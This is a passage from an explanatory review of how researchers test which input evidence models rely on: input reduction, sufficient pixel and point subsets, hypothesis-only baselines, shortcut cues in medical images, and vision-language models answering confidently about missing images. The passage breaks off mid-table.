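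One passage explains that John Jacob Astor IV gave Tesla money for a lighting system, which Tesla spent on his Colorado Springs experiments instead. The question is "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The model answered correctly with a confidence of 0.78. Input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", and the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. The sufficiency drop is therefore −0.13. In each of the three tasks, about two words remained on average.

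Feng and colleagues then gave different groups of people the original and reduced versions of 200 examples per task that the model had got right. The last column shows the result after an attempted remedy.

| Task | People's score on the original | On the reduced version | On the reduced version after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| Sentence follows | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
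| Sentence does neither | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| Sentence contradicts | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| Questions about an image | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except in the first row, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. The model's accuracy on these examples is 100% by construction, so the useful measure is how far people's scores fell. They fell almost 50 points on passages and on sentences that follow, but fewer than three on sentences that neither follow nor contradict, because a vague fragment gives people a reason to answer "neither".

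Another group saw each original with two shortened versions, one from input reduction and one from random deletion, and said which of the two they preferred. For passages, they chose the input reduction version 53.7% of the time, barely more than chance.

The intermediate steps show how the search arrives at such fragments. One passage gives the practice grounds of two football teams, and the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The search removed "Broncos" first. Without that word, a person can't tell which team the question is about, but the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9. A word's importance can also change abruptly as other words are removed. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third. A ranking calculated once, on the full sentence,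 would not show this change.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to correct labels on sensible inputs, and nothing in it teaches the model to be unsure about nonsense. Their remedy was further training with two goals:

maximise: sum of log f(y | x) over ordinary examples + λ × sum of H(f(· | x̃)) over reduced examples

f(y | x) is the probability the model gives the correct label y for the input x, and x̃ is a reduced example. H is entropy, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over all the answers, and λ sets the balance between the goals. After this training, accuracy on ordinary examples hardly changed. For questions about passages, the average remainder grew from 2.3 words to 5.0. The remainder in the Tesla example became "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. As the table shows, people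 did better on most of the new remainders. Training on randomly shortened examples had no such benefit.

The remedy worked on the model's confidence, but it is less clear whether it changed the evidence the model uses for full questions. The original model may already have used "spend" and "Astor" when they were present and guessed when they were not. Even with the question cut to "did", the model still had the passage. A passage about money spent on experiments suggests its own answer, and even people scored 32 with the passage available.

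Feng and colleagues gave 150 of the reduced sentence pairs to a model with a different design, and it gave the same answer as the first model 81.3% of the time. Both models had evidently learned something similar from the same kind of data.

### Five per cent of the pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, carried out this kind of search on single pixels. They looked for sufficient input subsets. Let f(x) be the network's confidence in its original answer. A sufficient input subset S is a set of pixels for which f(x with only S visible) ≥ τ, and which contains no pixel that it could do without. They set the threshold τ at 0.99 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The search is called backward selection:

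1. Try masking each remaining pixel in turn, using the average pixel value as the fill-in.
2. Permanently mask the pixel whose loss lowers the confidence least.
3. Repeat until no pixels remain, and record the order.
4. Starting from an empty image, put pixels back in reverse order until the confidence reaches τ.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, so this takes about 525,000 runs of the network. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would need more than a billion. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, Carter and colleagues therefore ranked the pixels by gradient and masked them in batches. The resulting subsets are still sufficient, but may be larger than necessary.

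On CIFAR-10, an average of less than 5% of a picture's pixels, or about 50 scattered dots, was enough. When the researchers kept exactly 5% of each picture's pixels, three networks classified what was left as accurately as the full pictures and with slightly more confidence (average sufficiency drops of −0.035, −0.016 and −0.012). The same number of pixels chosen at random was much less informative.

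To see whether people could use these dots, Carter and colleagues asked four participants to sort 100 pictures into the ten categories. They showed 5% of the pixels first, then 30%, then 50%, chosen by the network's own ranking. In the 5% versions, people could not make out any meaningful features of the objects. Four participants are too few for a precise estimate, but the contrast with the networks is large. Practice does not explain the difference, since the networks had trained only on complete pictures and the sparse ones were new to them too.

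Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a network treats parts of an image that mean nothing to people as strong evidence for a category. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples (images with tiny changes designed to cause errors) had the same problem. Averaging the outputs of several networks, or hiding random pixels during training, reduced it.

### Could the dots be real evidence?

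One reply, which Carter and colleagues accept, is that the network has made no mistake, because the dots may carry real information about the category that people don't see. To test this, they reduced every training picture to its 5% subset, trained new networks on these subsets alone and tested them on the subsets of new pictures. Accuracy was almost as high as with full pictures. On ImageNet, 10% of the pixels were also enough, and many of them lay along the borders of the photographs.

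This test is less conclusive than it looks, because a network that had seen the whole picture chose which pixels to keep. If it tends to keep pixels along the top for ships and in the middle for frogs, the positions of the pixels reveal its answer regardless of their colours. Carter and colleagues selected pixels for the category the network predicted rather than the true one, so the correct label could not leak in. But the prediction still could, and it is usually right. Random subsets can't leak anything in this way, and they were less informative, but they also miss the most useful pixels.

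The search procedure can also affect the pattern of dots. For one of the networks, the chosen pixels clustered along the bottom edge, and Carter and colleagues traced this to how their procedure broke ties.

Other networks classified the dots poorly. One network classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy. A second network of the same design, trained on the same pictures from a different random start, reached 25.8% on those subsets, and two other designs reached 29.2% and 27.5%. Guessing would give about 10%. These low scores suggest that the dots don't carry a plain signal that any network trained on these pictures would learn. Carter and colleagues conclude that the pictures contain many different usable patterns and that each network learns to use its own set of them. Each subset may also work partly because of a quirk of the network that chose it, especially since a nearly blank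 picture is unlike the pictures used in training.

Even if the signal is real, it differs from the evidence people use. Carter and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on rulers in the photographs. The rulers were informative because dermatologists had included them when they already suspected cancer. A classifier that depends on rulers can score well on such photographs and fail in a clinic that never uses rulers.

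Some researchers now build the search into training. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) train a classifier together with a second network that selects which regions of the image the classifier receives. Noise with the same average and spread as the image fills the rest. The classifier stays nearly as accurate with much of each image removed, and it was trained on masked images, so they are not a new kind of input. But the second network receives the whole image, so the outline of the regions it selects could still reveal the category.

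### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets

A small sufficient subset does not show that the network ignores everything else. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, give definitions that make the distinction exact:

- A set of pixels is *sufficient* if the network gives its original label when all other pixels are masked.
- It is *necessary* if masking it, and nothing else, changes the label.
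- It is *complete* if it is both sufficient and necessary.

In each case the set must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller set inside it meets the same conditions. Researchers can also require the network's confidence to stay above a threshold, such as 90% of the original value, because a network with 1,000 categories can rank one first with very little confidence. In one example, the network labelled a photograph of a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6, while a tiny sufficient set from the photograph gave the right label with a confidence of 0.04.

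An image can have several sufficient sets because it often contains the same information more than once. For example, a hypothetical network might output "horse" if it detects either the mane or both the ear and the muzzle. If a picture shows all three, the mane alone is sufficient, and so are the ear and muzzle together.

| Visible or masked part | Label if only this part is visible | Label if only this part is masked | Status |
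|---|---|---|---|
| Mane | Horse | Horse | Sufficient |
| Ear and muzzle | Horse | Horse | Sufficient |
| Ear | Other | Horse | Neither |
| Ear and mane | Horse | Other | Complete |
| Muzzle and mane | Horse | Other | Complete |

The two sufficient sets share no parts, and neither is necessary, as with the two words in the OR model. To change the label, an experimenter must disrupt both sets by masking the mane and at least one of the other two parts.

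In this example, every sufficient set overlaps with every necessary set. Kelly and Chockler prove that this holds for any monotonic classifier, meaning that once it produces a label, revealing more of the original image never changes that label. If a sufficient set S and a necessary set N had no pixel in common, masking N would leave all of S visible. S alone produces the label, and any other visible pixels can't change it, so the label would stay and N would not be necessary.

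Real image networks are not monotonic. In a photograph of a ladybird, Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels that was enough to produce the correct label. When they added at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph, the label changed to a kind of newt, although the complete photograph was labelled "ladybird". They therefore also define a stronger kind of sufficient set, which must keep the label whichever other pixels are visible. The dots in the CIFAR-10 experiments had to keep the label only when everything else was masked.

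Checking whether a set meets any of these definitions exactly is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm stays fast as the number of pixels grows. Kelly and Chockler use an approximation. They rank the pixels by estimated influence and work down the ranking, adding each pixel to a blank image and masking it in the original. They stop when the network gives the filled-in image the original label with enough confidence and no longer gives that label to the masked image. They then add more pixels, some of which lower the confidence, to match the original confidence exactly.

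Across three networks and three collections of photographs, sets of pixels sufficient for a network to reach its label took up about 4% of the image on average. Sets that were complete and also reproduced the original confidence took up about 53%.

This limits what a strange-looking sufficient set can reveal about shared evidence. Suppose people recognise the horse by its ear and muzzle, and the network can answer correctly from either those parts or the mane. If a search returns only the mane, the network will appear to use different evidence from people. An experimenter can find out that the ear and muzzle are also enough only by keeping them and masking the rest. PointNet, a network for three-dimensional shapes introduced in 2017, at least makes the search easy, because researchers can use its internal computation to identify a small set of points that is enough to reproduce its output.

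## 2017–2025: Removing points and parts from three-dimensional shapes

PointNet takes a point cloud as input, a list of points on an object's surface, each with three coordinates. Laser scanners produce point clouds, and researchers also make them by placing points at random on computer-designed objects. ModelNet40, a common test collection, has 12,311 designs in 40 categories, and experimenters usually represent each design by 1,024 points.

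Removing points is simpler than removing part of a photograph, because the points have no fixed order and don't sit on a grid. Deleting a point only shortens the list, so it doesn't have to be replaced with something like a grey patch.

Deleting points can still do more than remove evidence, because it also makes the cloud less dense. A network called DGCNN, for example, compares each point with its 20 nearest neighbours. Those neighbours make up about 2% of a cloud of 1,024 points but about 10% if only 205 remain, so each comparison covers a much larger part of the shape.

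Position and scale can change too, because experimenters usually shift and resize each cloud to fit a sphere with a radius of 1. If a floor lamp extends from a height of −1 to 1 and an experimenter deletes the bottom quarter, centring and resizing the rest moves a point at height 0 to −0.33. If the experimenter skips this step, the remaining shape is off-centre, unlike the shapes the network trained on.

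### The points that fix PointNet's output

Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, designed a network for such lists and presented it at a conference the following year. It processes each point separately and calculates K numbers, or features, for it. A step called max-pooling then keeps only the largest value of each feature, and the rest of the network classifies the shape from those K values:

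f(S) = γ(maximum of h(x) over all points x in S)

Here S is the cloud, h(x) is the list of features for point x, and γ is the final classifier. Take an invented cloud with four points and two features:

| Point | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Largest value | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The classifier receives only 0.9 and 0.8, which come from A and B. These two points form the critical set. Deleting C, D or both does not change the classifier's input, and neither does adding a new point, unless one of its features exceeds the current maximum for that feature.

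Qi and colleagues prove this for any number of points and features. For every cloud S, there is a critical set C and a larger set N such that f(T) = f(S) for any cloud T that contains all of C and nothing outside N. N contains every position whose features do not exceed the maxima for S, and C has at most K points, where K is the number of features.

The critical set is therefore sufficient in the stronger sense that Kelly and Chockler defined for images, since the output stays the same whichever of the other original points are present. PointNet has 1,024 features and a standard cloud has 1,024 points, so the limit of K points does not rule out a critical set that contains the whole cloud. In practice the set is smaller, because one point can supply the maximum for several features. The proof covers only the basic network. The full version first realigns the cloud with a matrix that a smaller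 network calculates from the same points, so deleting a point outside the critical set could change the matrix and therefore the output.

This design helps explain why PointNet tolerates missing points. When Qi and colleagues randomly deleted half the points, its accuracy fell by only 3.8 percentage points. In a similar test, VoxNet's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 46.0%. VoxNet first converts the cloud into a grid of filled and empty cells. In this kind of network, deleting points can empty a cell, which leaves something like a grey patch in an image.

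The critical points trace a rough skeleton of the object, like a sketch a person might draw. But being in the critical set doesn't show how much a point matters. In the invented cloud, deleting A lowers the first maximum only from 0.9 to 0.8, because C is almost as high. Deleting B lowers the second from 0.8 to 0.5. The critical set also preserves the exact output, so a smaller set may be enough to keep just the label.

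### Dropping the highest-scored points

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, gave every point its own score. Testing every combination of deletions would take far too long, and a deletion has no gradient, because a point is either present or absent. They therefore approximated deletion by gradually moving a point towards the centre of the cloud. The centre is in the same place for every object, so a point there should reveal little about the category.

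To check this, they deleted 100 points from each of thousands of clouds and moved the same 100 points to the centre in a copy. PointNet gave both versions the same label in more than 95% of the pairs. The score they used is:

s = −(∂L/∂r) × r²

Here r is the point's distance from the centre and L is the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct category a low probability. A point has a positive score if moving it inwards raises the loss. The factor r² comes from rescaling the distances. It gives outer points more weight, so a point at a distance of 0.8 scores four times as high as one at 0.4 with the same gradient.

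Zheng and colleagues deleted the five highest-scored points, recalculated the scores and repeated this until 200 points were gone. They calculated the scores only once when deleting the lowest-scored points. The table shows accuracy on ModelNet40. PointNet++ is a later version of PointNet that applies it to nested groups of neighbouring points.

| Network | 0 to 200 random points deleted | 200 highest-scored deleted | 200 lowest-scored deleted |
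|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87–89% | 44.3% | 91.4% |
| PointNet++ | 88–90% | 58.5% | 91.1% |
| DGCNN | 89–91% | 64.2% | 91.3% |

Random deletion barely affects any of the three networks, but they depend heavily on particular points. The scores also identify those points better than the critical set does. When Zheng and colleagues deleted the critical points that supplied the most features, PointNet's accuracy fell only to 58.1%.

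The rise in the last column is less surprising than it looks. The scores depend on the correct category, so deleting points that lower that category's probability steers the network towards the right answer. The random baseline also isn't ideal, because the highest-scored points form clusters and deleting them leaves a hole, while deleting scattered random points doesn't. Deleting a random patch of 200 neighbouring points would be a fairer comparison.

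Much of the effect also seems to depend on recalculating the scores. Tayyub, Sarmad and Schönborn calculated them only once in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Point Clouds using Gradient-based Visualisations* (2022). For PointNet, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.89 when they removed the highest-scored points first and 0.92 when they removed the lowest-scored first, so the ranking made little difference. With their own maps, the areas were 0.53 and 0.91.

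Removing the points that Zheng and colleagues chose for PointNet also considerably impaired PointNet++ and DGCNN. The three networks may rely on some of the same parts, or a hole in those places may disrupt any network. Zheng and colleagues write that the deleted clusters, such as the base of a lamp, are critical to human eyes too, but they did not test this with participants.

Tayyub and colleagues trained networks to tell metal flanges with four holes from flanges with eight. PointNet++ recognised the four-hole flanges from the spaces between the holes. The researchers consider this contrary to human reasoning, although a wide space is good evidence when the only alternative has eight holes. They tested people only on how well they could read the maps.

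### Where a removed point should go

Moving points to the centre can add evidence as well as remove it. In the invented cloud, deleting D has no effect, but if the second feature has a value of 0.95 for a point at the centre, moving D there raises that feature's maximum from 0.8 to 0.95. *InfoCons* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that PointNet classifies a cloud as a guitar with 99.2% certainty when all 1,024 points are at the centre.

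Mulawade, Garth and Wiebel (2025), in *XAI for Point Cloud Data using Perturbations based on Meaningful Segmentation*, noticed the same problem when they moved a chair's seat and backrest to the centre, which left a clump of points floating between the legs. They now move the points onto a randomly chosen point of the remaining shape instead. When they removed an aeroplane's wings this way, the output was the same whether the points went to the tail or the fuselage.

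For PointNet, replacing points with copies of a remaining point is equivalent to deleting them, because the network takes the maximum of each feature across all points, and a copy has the same features as the original. It may not be equivalent for DGCNN, where many copies of the same point could fill up the lists of nearest neighbours.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing Point Cloud Classifiers by Curvature Smoothing*, keep the points but flatten the shape, because they argue that a moved point always remains part of it. Their method smooths away edges and corners, gradually turning a closed object into a sphere. They compared their maps with those of Zheng and colleagues on a network called PointConv, using the average score as the highest-ranked parts were removed, so lower is better. Their maps did better when parts were smoothed away (0.22 against 0.26) but worse when points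 were deleted (0.41 against 0.28). For a tent, their method picked out the flat ground, while the other picked out points along the frame, so the part that matters most to the network depends partly on how the experimenter removes it.

Xing and Lagniez (2026), in *MiSS*, fill each removed region with a patch from another object, resized to fit and with the same number of points, so that no holes remain. They divide each ModelNet40 shape into 16 regions and look for the smallest group that keeps the label under most random replacements, much like searches for minimal sufficient sets in images. The groups they found for PointNet kept the label in about 90% of replacements, compared with 83–85% for groups from four older methods. However, a patch can add its own evidence, since a piece of a chair leg may still suggest a chair. Xing and Lagniez caution that their results are not causal evidence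 and depend on the regions and the replacements.

### Thinned shapes for people and networks

Fu, Kellman and Lu (2025), in *Hierarchical Abstraction Enables Human-Like 3D Object Recognition in Deep Learning Models*, tested people and networks on the same incomplete shapes. They randomly deleted points from point clouds of 70 objects, keeping between 20% and 100% of the points. Each of 55 participants watched the clouds rotate for three seconds at a time and chose which of ten categories the object belonged to. The networks were DGCNN and Point Transformer, which uses attention weights to combine information from neighbouring points. Both were trained on clouds with random points missing.

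With 20% of the points left, people answered 86.4% correctly, Point Transformer 87.1% and DGCNN 48.6%. Each object accounts for 1.4 percentage points of a network's accuracy, so people and Point Transformer differed by less than one object. When the shapes were shown upside down, another 47 people did worse than the first group had done on upright shapes, but they still outperformed both networks.

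Point Transformer repeatedly reduces the number of points it processes, combining fine detail into a coarser description. When Fu and colleagues removed these steps, the network's accuracy on sparse clouds fell. Adding them to DGCNN raised its accuracy at the lowest density from 48.6% to 82.9%. Fu and colleagues conclude that the steps help a network represent an object's overall shape. The steps may instead make the network less sensitive to the spacing between points.

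In a second experiment, Fu and colleagues disturbed local geometry but kept the overall shape. They rebuilt each object from small cubes, like a Lego model, and placed new points on the surfaces of the cubes. Sixty people answered 84.3% correctly with cubes of size 0.1 and 66.8% with cubes of size 0.2. DGCNN's accuracy fell from 95.7% to 74.3%. Fu and colleagues describe this fall as sharp and take it as a sign that DGCNN relies mainly on local features. The experiment is weak support for that explanation, because people's accuracy fell by almost as much and DGCNN was more accurate than people at both sizes.

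Across all conditions, people's accuracy correlated more strongly with Point Transformer's (0.711) than with DGCNN's (0.545), so people and Point Transformer tended to find the same conditions difficult. They may still rely on different parts, because random thinning leaves every large part in place. If the back of a chair has 300 points, about 60 remain at the lowest density. People could recognise the chair by its back and a network could recognise it by its legs, and their accuracy curves could still be identical because both parts survive. An experiment would have to delete the back or the legs to reveal the difference.

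Random thinning can remove very small details. When 20% of the points remain, a five-point knob disappears about a third of the time. Thinning therefore tests dependence on fine detail better than dependence on particular parts. PointNet also tolerates random thinning, even though it processes each point separately and has no special mechanism for relating neighbouring points.

### Concepts, contours and named parts

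InfoCons, the method of Li and colleagues, aims to find groups of points that both affect the output and form a recognisable part. It trains a small additional network to give each point a score, with the following goal:

maximise: I(C; y) − β × I(x; C)

Here x is the full cloud, C is the selected part and y is the network's answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and β sets the penalty for selecting more than necessary. During training, the method replaces the internal features of low-scored points with noise. Points are deleted from the input later, to test the scores.

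In one example, DGCNN misclassified a bench as a sofa. The highest-scored points formed the outline of a sofa, and the lowest-scored points formed the seat, which benches and sofas both have. A person could understand this mistake, which makes the explanation plausible but doesn't show that it is faithful.

To test faithfulness, Li and colleagues deleted the 500 highest-scored points from each cloud and measured DGCNN's accuracy:

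| Source of the scores | Accuracy after deletion |
|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, calculated once | 89.9% |
| Zheng and colleagues, 20 rounds | 79.9% |
| InfoCons, calculated once | 73.5% |
| InfoCons, 20 rounds | 63.7% |
| LIME adapted to point clouds, 1,000 runs of the network | 45.2% |

Removing the points LIME selected reduced accuracy the most, although Li and colleagues found its selections hard to interpret. They also warn that a larger fall in accuracy may mean only that the remaining cloud no longer resembles a real object. The table therefore doesn't show which method best identifies the evidence in the intact shape. Li and colleagues judged from pictures whether the groups of points made sense to people.

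*Do Point Cloud Models Learn Object Contour Features?* (Tan, 2025) reports that networks built like PointNet learn the contours of objects in their intermediate layers, and presents this as a challenge to the view that their decisions depend on critical points. The two ideas seem compatible, since max-pooling may select a few points whose features respond to contours. Tayyub and colleagues likewise found high scores at wingtips, table corners and the edges of holes, and low scores on flat surfaces. But a network can represent a contour without its answer depending on it.

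The study by Mulawade and colleagues comes closest to removing the evidence people use, because it tests parts that people have names for, such as wings, wheels and seats. A separate network, trained on labelled examples, finds the parts. The researchers then test each part for necessity and sufficiency.

They compared eight aeroplanes. Removing the wings had the largest effect for the four planes with two engines, while removing the fuselage had the largest effect for the four with four engines. Their explanation is that two engines on each side still showed where the wings had been, which makes this case similar to the OR model.

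These comparisons have no random baseline, so part of the effect may come from the size of the wings. The scores also ignore the direction of the change, so a part can rank highly because removing it made the network more confident. Although people named the parts, nobody asked them which ones they needed to recognise an aeroplane.

### The missing experiment

There does not appear to be a published study that removes the parts of a three-dimensional shape that people marked as important for recognition. Such an experiment could work as follows:

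1. Show people clouds with random combinations of parts hidden, and score each part as in Bubbles.
2. Delete the highest-scoring part from each cloud. In separate copies, delete the lowest-scoring part and a randomly placed patch, with the same number of neighbouring points each time.
3. Keep the original centre and scale. Repeat the test with patches from other objects in place of the deleted points, in case the result depends on the method of removal.
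4. Give the same altered clouds to new participants and to several networks, and measure how much each does worse. Then test the chosen parts alone.

If people and a network both do much worse without the back of a chair than without a patch of the same size elsewhere, both probably depend on the back. If only people do worse, the network does not need the back. Deleting parts in pairs would also help with objects like the four-engined planes, whose engines can make up for missing wings.

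## 2018–2026: Withholding all the evidence a person would need

The most extreme removal test takes away everything a person would need to answer, such as the photograph a question is about, and measures how often the model is still correct. If accuracy stays well above guessing, the rest of the input must contain cues to the answer.

Researchers withhold the evidence in two ways. Some train a new model on inputs without it, which shows what cues the dataset contains. Others withhold it only when testing a model that was trained on complete inputs. Neither method directly shows what a model does when it has the evidence.

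### A hypothesis without its premise

Natural language inference is the sentence-pair task that Feng and colleagues used for input reduction. The first sentence is called the premise and the second the hypothesis. Without the premise, a person has no basis for deciding whether the hypothesis follows from it, contradicts it or does neither.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on hypotheses alone, using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. On SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs, it chose the correct label 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of text, it scored about 53%, compared with 35% for the most common label.

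The cues came from the way crowdworkers had written the hypotheses. Each worker saw a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the true sentence, workers often made the caption vaguer, replacing "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with a phrase like "at least". For the sentence that might be true, they added a purpose or an adjective such as "tall". For the false one, they used a negative word or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Even the word "cat" signaled a contradiction, probably because so many of the captions were about dogs.

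Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets with a neural network. To find giveaway words, they calculated:

p(label | word) = uses of the word in hypotheses with that label / all uses of the word

In SNLI, all 52 uses of "Nobody" were in contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 uses of "sleeping". The network beat the most common label on six datasets and only equalled it on the other four. Four of the ten show why this baseline matters:

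| Dataset | Hypothesis only | Always the most common label |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (three labels) | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| SPR (two labels) | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| ADD-1 (two labels) | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK (three labels) | 56.9% | 56.9% |

The network scored 85.3% on ADD-1 because it had learned to give the same answer every time. That score is therefore not evidence of strong cues, even though random guessing between the two labels would give only 50%. The network's lower score on SNLI is much better evidence of cues.

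A cue can also be legitimate knowledge. Some SPR hypotheses state that a participant in an event was sentient. Without the premise, the network correctly accepted this for "experts" and rejected it for "the campaign", as a person could. In another dataset, FN+, the cue was grammar, because automatic word replacement had often produced ungrammatical hypotheses with the label "not entailed".

Having language models write the hypotheses does not solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers given only the hypothesis also reach high accuracy on such data. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences worked much better on other models' sentences than on the crowdworkers' sentences in SNLI, which suggests that language models share writing habits that differ somewhat from crowdworkers'.

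### Questions without images, answers without questions

*Ask Your Neurons* (2015), an early test of this kind, included people. Participants who answered questions about photographs without seeing them were right 7.86% of the time. A model trained on the questions alone reached 17.15%, and the best model with access to the images reached only 19.43%. The participants had to rely on common sense, while the model had also learned which answers were common in the dataset.

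*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) describes such patterns in a popular dataset for visual question answering. "Tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of questions that began "What sport is". For questions that began "Do you see a", always answering "yes" gave an accuracy of 87%. The question writers could see the image, so they tended to ask about things that were in it.

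To weaken these patterns, Goyal and colleagues showed workers a question, its answer and 24 images similar to the original. The workers picked an image for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. The table shows models trained on the original data:

| Model | Original test | Balanced test |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 27.4% | 24.0% |
| Question only | 48.2% | 41.4% |
| Best model with images | 60.4% | 54.2% |

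The best model with images lost 6.1 points on the balanced test, almost as much as the question-only model. This suggests it had relied partly on the wording of the questions, although the new images may also have been harder. After training on a similar amount of balanced data, the model with images led the question-only model by 14.6 points, up from 12.8.

Researchers have also rearranged existing data to make the cues misleading. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) introduced test sets in which the usual answer to each type of question differs from the one in training. *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* (2018) made the question-only test part of training. A second model learns to answer from the main model's representation of the question, while the main model learns to make this difficult.

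In multiple-choice tests, researchers can withhold the question and show only the options. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) tested large language models this way, with a few examples in the prompt but no special training. In 11 of 12 cases, the models scored significantly higher than they would have by always choosing the most common answer, and larger models tended to do better. Correct options may differ in style from wrong ones, but the options can also hint at the question, so success doesn't have to come from a flaw in how they were written.

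### X-rays without lungs, skin images without lesions

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many studies reported that networks could diagnose the disease from chest X-rays with accuracies above 90%. Most took their COVID-19 images from one collection and their other images from elsewhere, so a network might have learned to recognise the collection. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, tested this possibility:

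1. They took X-rays from four collections, only one of which supplied COVID-19 cases.
2. They resized each image so that its shorter side was 360 pixels and covered the centre with a black square of 300 by 300 pixels, hiding most of the lungs.
3. They trained a network to name the collection that each image came from.

The network separated each pair of collections with an AUC between 0.928 and 0.999. The AUC is the chance that the network ranks a random image from one collection above a random image from the other, so guessing gives 0.5. The network could have used image contrast, for instance, which was unusually strong in one collection.

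In a second experiment, the researchers trained the network to separate the covered COVID-19 images from two of the other collections, then tested it on the remaining one. The AUC was 0.68 or 0.62 when they tested it on either of two collections, and between 0.36 and 0.42 on the other, which contained X-rays of children. The network had not been trained on children's X-rays and tended to classify them as COVID-19 cases. One published study with an accuracy of 98% had taken all its healthy images from that children's collection.

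These results show that a network could do well in such studies without using evidence from the lungs, but not that the published networks did so, because Maguolo and Nanni trained their own network on images with the lungs hidden.

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, hid skin lesions in stages. They first blackened the inside of each lesion, then covered its outline with a box, and finally enlarged the box to hide the lesion's size as well. At each stage, they trained and tested a network on images with the same alteration, so the black areas were familiar to it. The table shows its AUC for telling melanoma from benign lesions. In the last column, the test images came from a different collection than the training images.

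| Visible part | Same collection | Different collection |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Skin and the lesion's outline | 0.773 | 0.723 |
| Skin outside a box around the lesion | 0.771 | 0.713 |
| Skin outside a box covering about 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.715 |

With completely black images, the AUC was 0.50, as expected by chance. Bissoto and colleagues compare these results with an AUC of 0.67 for 157 German dermatologists who saw complete images. The comparison is rough because the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 images and had not trained on these collections.

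In a follow-up, *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020), Bissoto, Valle and Avila looked for the cues. They marked seven candidates in each image, including rulers, ink, hair and gel bubbles, but each correlated only modestly with the diagnosis. They think subtle differences in equipment or procedure are a more likely explanation than a combination of these weak cues.

The researchers also replaced everything outside the lesion with the average training image. With the largest boxes, the AUC fell from 0.711 to 0.598, which means much of the signal had come from the surrounding skin. Some of the remaining signal may have come from the boxes themselves. The researchers enlarged a box if the lesion did not fit inside, so the largest boxes still showed which lesions were largest.

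### Confident answers about missing images

Vision-language models accept both text and images and can answer in full sentences. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025 questions about images without attaching any. A suitable response would point out that the image is missing. The researchers call an answer a "mirage" if it describes the missing image without any sign of uncertainty.

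Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions in 20 categories, from bird photographs to brain scans. Another model, GPT-5, checked whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed doubt. The mirage rate, the share of responses that did neither, averaged more than 60% across the tested models. For most models, it rose to 90–100% when the prompt included a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence.

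Gemini-3-Pro invented a Texas licence plate number and a count of 98 people in a crowd. When asked about the same missing microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini-3-Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image. Diseases were more common in the answers than normal findings and refusals combined, and included heart attacks and melanomas. The prompt stated that one image was attached, though none was, which probably made a refusal less likely. But a similar situation could arise in practice if an upload failed and the model wasn't notified.

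Mirages were less common in the companies' own chat products than in models accessed through programming interfaces, but the difference disappeared when the prompt mentioned an attachment.

### The mirage score

A mirage may still contain the correct answer. To measure how often this happens, Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images (or video frames) and calculated:

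mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

The models were GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they kept 70–80% of their accuracy without images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were at the upper end.

The score makes no allowance for guessing, which inflates it. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions about medical scans. Suppose a model answers 75% of these correctly with the scans and tosses a coin without them. Its mirage score is 50 / 75 = 67%, although the questions have given it no help at all. A fairer measure subtracts the accuracy of guessing, g, from both numbers:

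adjusted score = (accuracy without images − g) / (accuracy with images − g)

MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images, has five options per question, so g is 20%. Asadi and colleagues give the number of correct answers without images for three models, from which both scores follow:

| Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
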